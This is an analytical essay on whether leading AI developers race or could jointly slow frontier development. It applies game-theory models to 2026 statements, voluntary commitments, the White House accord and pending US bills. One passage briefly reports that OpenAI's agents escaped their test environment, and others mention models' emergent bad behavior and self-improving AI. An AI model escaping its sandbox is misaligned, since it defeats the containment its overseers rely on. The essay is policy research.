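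Developers see much less of each other's research. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that went unnoticed for nearly two decades. In January, Bosworth said that Meta's new AI group had delivered its first models internally. Both companies chose when to disclose these results and how much to say. Staff who change employers may carry some knowledge with them. Jacob Coxon, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before leaving the industry in September 2026 and accusing both of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. But companies now publish less of their research than they used to, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

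Outsiders learned of OpenAI's training pause from Altman. If a rival has only a company's word that it has paused, the rival cannot be sure that it has, and the models' assumption that each firm immediately sees when another stops does not hold.

### What waiting would teach

Any company can learn about demand without investing. Even companies that have built little themselves can follow Anthropic's revenue and learn how much customers will pay for AI.

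Some technical information comes only from building. OpenAI ran its agents and found that they could escape the test environment. At Davos, Amodei said that Anthropic's safety research was very theoretical at first, and that its researchers later documented bad behavior as it emerged in actual models. Both are examples of what Pindyck called technical uncertainty.

Not every company has to build the next system in order to learn. If one developer publishes what it finds, all the others can learn from its experience, and researchers can keep studying a model for years after it is trained. Hassabis told the same audience that the technical risks were tractable given enough time and attention. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep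 up".

A pause would be worth more if researchers used it to study existing models and what they learned also applied to the next ones. Nobody knows how much of it will apply. A far more capable system may fail in ways that weaker ones never do, in which case waiting would resolve only part of the uncertainty.

### Profits that a new model would displace

Joint delay requires firms to have revenue that they would lose by moving first or by falling behind. Google has such revenue from its search business, which earned $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Chittum reports that search growth had slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent. Investors feared that AI was "cannibalizing the franchise".

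Joint delay requires that the companies that could break away also have something to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have no search business comparable to Google's and would gain from taking its customers, so Google could not have protected its search revenue by holding back.

AI developers do have revenue from their current models, but it may be too small, compared with what better models would bring, for joint delay to be possible. In the earlier upgrade example, each firm's revenue doubled once both had upgraded. If that increase were more than about 2.4-fold, with the other proportions unchanged, joint delay would be impossible. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in each of 2024 and 2025. If each year's improvements are treated as one upgrade, joint delay would have been possible only if demand for the old models would have more than quadrupled without them.

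This comparison is rough because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without better models. As growth slows, developers will have more existing revenue to protect relative to what an upgrade adds, and joint delay will become easier.

### The cost of being late and the cost of overspending

In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. He gave the example of a company that expects superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human intelligence, to take five years and plans accordingly, when it is possible in three (Fortune, 2025).

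If overspending would cost $200 billion and the chance of the earlier date is 20 percent, building for that date makes sense when being late would cost more than $800 billion. If the chance is 50 percent, the threshold falls to $200 billion. A company without rivals would lose only the profits of the years it missed. Zuckerberg's argument is about preemption because he fears being "out of position", a much larger loss that presupposes rivals will have taken the market by then.

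Amodei stresses the opposite error, buying too much computing power. He told an interviewer that he could not safely buy computing power assuming that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. At that rate, $10 billion becomes $1 trillion in two years, but at fivefold growth it becomes $250 billion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power and earned even $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026).

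The difference partly reflects the two companies' finances. Meta can pay for a mistake out of its advertising business, while a young company that depends on AI revenue might not survive one. In the models, the firm with the lower cost can afford to invest first, and the other does better by waiting longer. However, Amodei was warning about how much to buy and did not suggest that Anthropic stop expanding.

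Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was the most direct about the pressure to spend quickly. Fitzgerald quotes him calling AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and saying that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in".

These statements are evidence of what executives believe, or want others to believe. Zuckerberg and Jassy had to justify enormous spending to investors. Amodei had to explain why Anthropic was buying less computing power than its growth might suggest.

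### Whether they would slow down together

At Davos, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

In his discussion with Amodei, Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within a few years, and said he wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. He added that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach.

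The most quoted line from this discussion is "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer attributes it to Amodei, as do Fudenberg and Koh, but the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript attributes it to Hassabis. The attribution matters little because both men expressed the same wish elsewhere in the discussion.

Axios and Transformer both describe the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. That description is correct only if a company would still race ahead when it was sure the others would hold back. The executives' wish for a slower pace does not establish this, because players in a coordination problem also prefer mutual restraint to a race.

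The question Hassabis answered about a pause assumed that the other developers were willing. Taken literally, his answer describes a coordination problem. But the question was hypothetical, his answer did not commit him to anything, and advocating a pause is easier than keeping to one. An executive who expected to break a pause would have no reason to admit it.

The speakers also had their own interests. Amodei argued in the discussion against selling advanced chips to China. Withholding them would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Without those sales, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", which he was confident they could work out. The remark leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

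By September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all said publicly that they agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Their statements make it easier for each company to believe that the others might hold back, but do not commit any of them to doing so.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivals

The companies are spending faster than their current profits can easily support. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter, each company except Microsoft had negative free cash flow.

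Meta's product decisions support the same conclusion. Meta says its Muse models take a great deal of computing power to run, but it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable after that, once they earn revenue at scale. A firm without rivals would have a good reason to wait for costs to fall, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Meta could win customers before its rivals do by launching early, although it could also learn how to make the models cheaper by running them.

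People inside the companies also describe a race. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Many signers own shares in their employers or depend on them for income, so they could lose money if development slowed.

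Strong demand is the first reason to think the race is overstated. Customers want more computing power than the companies can supply, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year. In the running example, a firm without rivals invests immediately once demand is above 8.21. If demand for AI is already past the equivalent point, the companies would be building quickly even if they didn't fear each other. Negative cash flow is also normal for a fast-growing business whose assets last for years.

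People can benefit from describing AI development as a race. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* reports Zuckerberg's 2026 argument that a policy delaying American model releases by even a month could endanger American leadership. He was asking for faster construction and lighter regulation. He also said that companies copy breakthroughs within months. If that is right, each lead is short, and a month's delay matters only if a month's lead brings an advantage that competitors cannot undo by copying.

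Supply problems hold back the companies whatever their motives. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Shortages of memory chips have also slowed the growth of AI, and Hassabis told Semafor that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

As with restaurants that open early, total spending is not enough to tell whether companies are hurrying because of rivals or because of demand. Judging by the accounts of those involved, rivalry probably adds to the hurry, but it is unclear how much. A better test would be how rivals respond when something unrelated to demand, such as a construction delay, slows one company down. If they slowed down too, they had probably been racing; if they didn't, demand is the more likely explanation.

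### Which game fits which decision

Models in which a few large firms add capacity in steps fit data centers best. The companies can see each other's spending, they build repeatedly, and no single building wins the whole market. High demand explains much of the investment, and fear of losing customers probably brings some of it forward. In these models, rivals who see each other's capacity may keep part of the value of waiting or lose all of it. Overbuilding would mostly cost the companies, their lenders and their suppliers money.

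Releasing a finished model is closer to a preemption race, because a new model can win customers quickly. But the prize is usually modest, since a better model may replace it within months. Distillation also gives developers a reason to hold back, because rivals can train on a model's answers once they can use it. This risk affects release more than development, because a company can keep building in secret. Governments can also delay a release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to intervene twice in the summer of 2026, over models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. Waiting is worth most before a company publishes a model's weights, because it cannot undo that decision.

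The decision to start developing a much more capable system fits the models of shared catastrophe best. Going first could matter far more than it has so far if the system speeds up research on its successors. Rivals may not know the work has begun, and a serious failure could harm companies that held back. Current revenue gives developers little reason to delay together, since the new system might earn many times as much.

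Whether this last decision is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem depends on how developers weigh the prize against the danger. A company that expects a decisive lead and thinks the risk is small would go ahead even if its rivals waited. One that takes the risk as seriously as Amodei and Hassabis say they do would rather wait, if it could be confident that its rivals would too. In January 2026, neither man thought he could be confident that China would wait.

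## Which commitments would let AI developers wait

A developer that would rather wait needs some assurance about its rivals. A commitment can provide it by reducing the reward for leading, increasing the reward for following, making a developer bear more of the risk it creates, or letting rivals see what it is doing. Companies and governments tried several such measures in 2026, but by early December none limited the speed of every leading developer.

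### Promises that companies make alone

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its first Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise was unilateral because it applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

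Such a promise can be expensive to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of two firms that can slow down and resume, a firm that always kept pace with safety research while its rival raced would be worth about 8.0 times its current yearly profit, compared with 10.3 times if both raced.

A promise to go slowly only as long as rivals do exposes a firm to much less risk than an unconditional promise, because the firm can speed up if a rival does. It also gives the rival a reason to hold back, since speeding up would end the restraint on both sides. But the firms have to be able to see each other's pace, and they may still race if each expects the other to.

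OpenAI has made its safeguards conditional on rivals in a different way. In April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce the adjustment. This provision limits what OpenAI can lose to a careless competitor. It might also deter that competitor, whose advantage would shrink once OpenAI responded. However, it allows OpenAI to lower its standards because another company was careless, and OpenAI decides when the condition is met.

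OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the charter says, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A leader that trusted this promise would have one less rival to fear and could take more time, like the leader in the running example when the firms fix their roles in advance. The charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but again OpenAI judges whether a project qualifies. No rival can enforce the clause, and it doesn't bind the other companies in the race. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in September 2026, when *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as "beating OpenAI at its own game".

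Anthropic has since taken smaller steps by itself. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

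In Gan's model of three labs, arriving six weeks late would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 31.1 percent and its expected earnings by a little over 3 percent. These reductions are modest, but they depend on Gan's assumptions about how much a head start is worth. The delay may also shrink or grow by the time the lab finishes its AI model.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations of models a year, compared with four to six under the longer wait. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the period, but the company is also free to shorten it.

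These steps do not show that Anthropic is slowing down overall. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

Amodei (2026) gives a reason to expect rivals to copy voluntary measures anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the models' terms, a careful company then gains something by moving first, and rivals lose staff if they don't follow.

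This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. A long delay requires far more, and a rival may prefer to lose a few recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's staying at the front also encourages others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, but he thinks the leader's example has more influence.

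### Making a developer pay for the danger

In Tan's race between two states, a shared catastrophe does not deter a state that expects its rival to deploy, because it would suffer the same loss either way. A penalty that falls only on the deployer does not cancel out in this way. If the first state to deploy has to pay a liability P when its system fails, and the follower gets no share of the prize, leading is better than following only when V, the value of a safe system, is above

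(I + (1 − π)P) / π

The next table uses the earlier example, in which the chance of success (π) is 0.5, the cost of deploying (I) is 1, and each state's loss in a catastrophe (D) is 100. The two states together gain from deployment only when V is above 202.

| Liability P | Leading beats following above V = | The leader itself gains above V = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 102 |
| 10 | 12 | 112 |
| 100 | 102 | 202 |
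| 200 | 202 | 302 |

Tan concludes that the liability should be at least 2D, or 200 here. When a state fears its rival, it ignores its own loss of 100, so the penalty has to cover both states' losses. If it were confident that its rival would hold back, it would already count its own loss, and a liability of 100 would be enough.

A state would still fear coming second under the liability. In the last row, it would deploy at V = 250 at an expected loss, because following would be worse. But at that value the two states together gain, provided someone else receives the payment and it is not lost.

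Nobody can collect damages after an existential disaster, so Tan proposes collecting the money beforehand. The developer would put it in escrow, an account that an independent custodian controls, or in a catastrophe bond. The developer would lose the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

Losing the deposit is a different penalty from the one in the formula, which the deployer pays only after a failure. A developer that deploys without a certificate would be sure to lose its deposit, so the deposit can be smaller than the penalty in the formula. In the example, 100 is enough. A developer with a certificate would lose nothing and would still want to deploy before its rival, so it has to be hard to get a certificate for an unsafe system.

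The size of the deposit is a larger problem. Tan acknowledges that if D stands for global ruin, no company or government could post 2D, and recommends the rule mainly for severe disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit still raises the threshold. Tan also argues that it could help prevent the worst outcomes, because survivable and unsurvivable disasters come from the same faults, and developers cannot tell beforehand which kind a failure would cause. But a developer that expects to win everything may be willing to lose even a very large deposit.

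Companies can already be sued for harm they cause. Amodei says in his November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that new AI rules should not weaken this liability and that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Courts can enforce such claims, but only after the harm has happened, so liability does not answer the objection about existential disasters. A careful developer could also pay nothing for the danger that remains. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone is not enough.

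### Sharing the prize

The other way to change payoffs is to give the follower part of the prize. With a follower's share of S and no liability, leading is better only when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). Tan calculates the share that raises this threshold to the level at which the two states together gain:

S\* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example this is 49.5 percent, and smaller shares do much less.

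| Follower's share | Leading beats following above V = |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 49% | 100 |
| 49.5% | 202 |

The share has to be nearly equal because the loss from a catastrophe is so much larger than the cost of deployment. If D were 1 instead of 100, a 25 percent share would be enough. With an exactly equal split, the follower would get as much as the leader without paying to deploy, so each state would want the other to go first. Tan accepts the risk of waiting too long, reasoning that premature deployment could end benefits that delay would only postpone.

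Sharing makes liability much more effective. If the follower gets 40 percent, a liability of about 38 has the same effect as a liability of 200 when the winner takes everything. Even so, a deposit covering the smaller liability would be about 38 times the cost of deployment.

Tan proposes a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in 2020 as a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. Tan describes it as a treaty that would redistribute profits from AGI. Each dollar the leader gives to its rival reduces the gap between leading and following by two dollars, because the leader loses it and the follower gains it, while a dollar given to anyone else reduces the gap by only one. In the example, the winner would have to give 99 percent of the prize to third parties to get the same effect as giving 49.5 percent to its rival.

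An agreement to share the prize is hardest to enforce in the case Tan considers. If AGI gives the winner control over its rival, no court or army could make the winner share. Companies within one country could rely on that country's courts, as long as the winner remained subject to them. They could also exchange ownership stakes before the race is decided, although competition authorities might object. Neither the White House accord nor Amodei's outline for legislation provides for sharing the prize.

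### Common limits and ways to check them

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check training methods as well as finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevents this. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

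Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and has begun working with such evaluators. This step changes what others can know, which a conditional promise depends on, but it does not limit speed. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. To reassure rivals, the evaluators would also have to tell outsiders whether the company was keeping its promises.

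Verification can also make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan expects it to calm rivals while both are far from AGI, since each can see that the other is not about to deploy. But a state that learns its rival is nearly ready may rush to deploy an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

In November, Amodei outlined US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. If Congress passed such a law, waiting would no longer be voluntary, and competitors would have to wait too. The table compares the outline with other measures.

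| Measure | Limits speed? | Binds every relevant rival? | Allows checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline for a law | Yes | No, only companies under US law | Yes, through embedded evaluators |
| Open letter on pacing | No | No | Asks for tools that would |
| White House accord | No | No, it is voluntary | Partly, through outside auditors |
| Paris Call | No | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
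| FRONTIER Act | No general limit | No, only companies under US law | Yes, through evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Can delay releases | No, only companies under US law | Yes, through evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act | Could limit the growth of capabilities | No, only companies under US law | Yes, through government evaluators inside companies |
| US-China talks | No | Includes both governments, but no binding limit | A channel for reporting incidents |

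The open letter, which Fudenberg and Koh say more than 1,300 computer scientists signed, asks the US government only to support developing tools for pacing. Rivals would need such tools to verify a limit, but the tools would not make anyone slow down.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check its internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

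The accord has no penalties and does not mention speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by arriving early. The companies do not have to publish the audit results, so a rival may learn little from the audits. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but even then each company would choose its own speed. The accord could still make development safer at any given speed.

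Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The three bills in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would reduce the reward for finishing first but leave companies free to race in private. Only the SAFE AI Act, which is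 still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is as long as the full-speed takeoff lasts in the AI Futures Project's example.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The incident channel could help each side learn from the other's accidents, but it does not show either side how fast the other is advancing.

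### Objections to a common limit

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a speed limit among themselves. Even the regular meetings on safety standards that the accord calls for may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites. Gan points out that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards work instead of banning them outright. He suggests treating agreements about research pace differently from agreements about prices or output. A speed limit set by law would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree on one.

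A limit could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If every lab in Gan's model slows down equally, their relative positions stay the same, which makes the rule easier for the leader to accept. Critics object to it for the same reason. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. But Karpf also thinks the current race is a recipe for the worst outcomes. He objects to who sets the limit, and a public regulator could address much of his concern. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would also leave smaller companies room to catch up.

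Developers outside the agreement are harder to deal with. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. If Chinese developers are only months behind, as Hassabis said in January, American companies could not slow down by that much and stay ahead unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and, according to Mowshowitz, thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies to the extent that they learn from American models. Chip restrictions may make a shorter slowdown possible, but they cannot replace an agreement if the slowdown has to last for years.

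Waiting also delays benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still favors pacing, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures, which he says was not true when others proposed a pause in 2023. In Gan's model, a year's delay costs the labs about 3 percent of their expected earnings, so they would accept it under a common rule in exchange for a small reduction in danger. That figure leaves out the people who would die waiting for a cure and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone except the labs.

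The last objection is that companies would keep building data centers during a pause and then race ahead with the unused computing power. In Gan's model, a lab would have four times as much computing power after a year's pause. Research speed there rises with the square root of computing power, so the lab would advance twice as fast at first. Gan's formulas imply that a takeoff that normally takes 18 months would take about 11 after the pause, so the 12-month pause would delay the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

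The pause would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if computing power also stopped growing. Halving the share of computing power that labs use for capability research would delay the end by about four months and leave the chance at 66 percent. The pause does better because it gives safety researchers a full extra year before the most dangerous stage begins.

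This result assumes that reaching a new level of capability quickly is more dangerous only because it leaves less time for safety research. Critics of pauses worry that a sudden jump in capability afterward would leave developers no time to notice problems and react. If they are right, a pause should come with a limit on new computing power or a speed limit that continues after development resumes.
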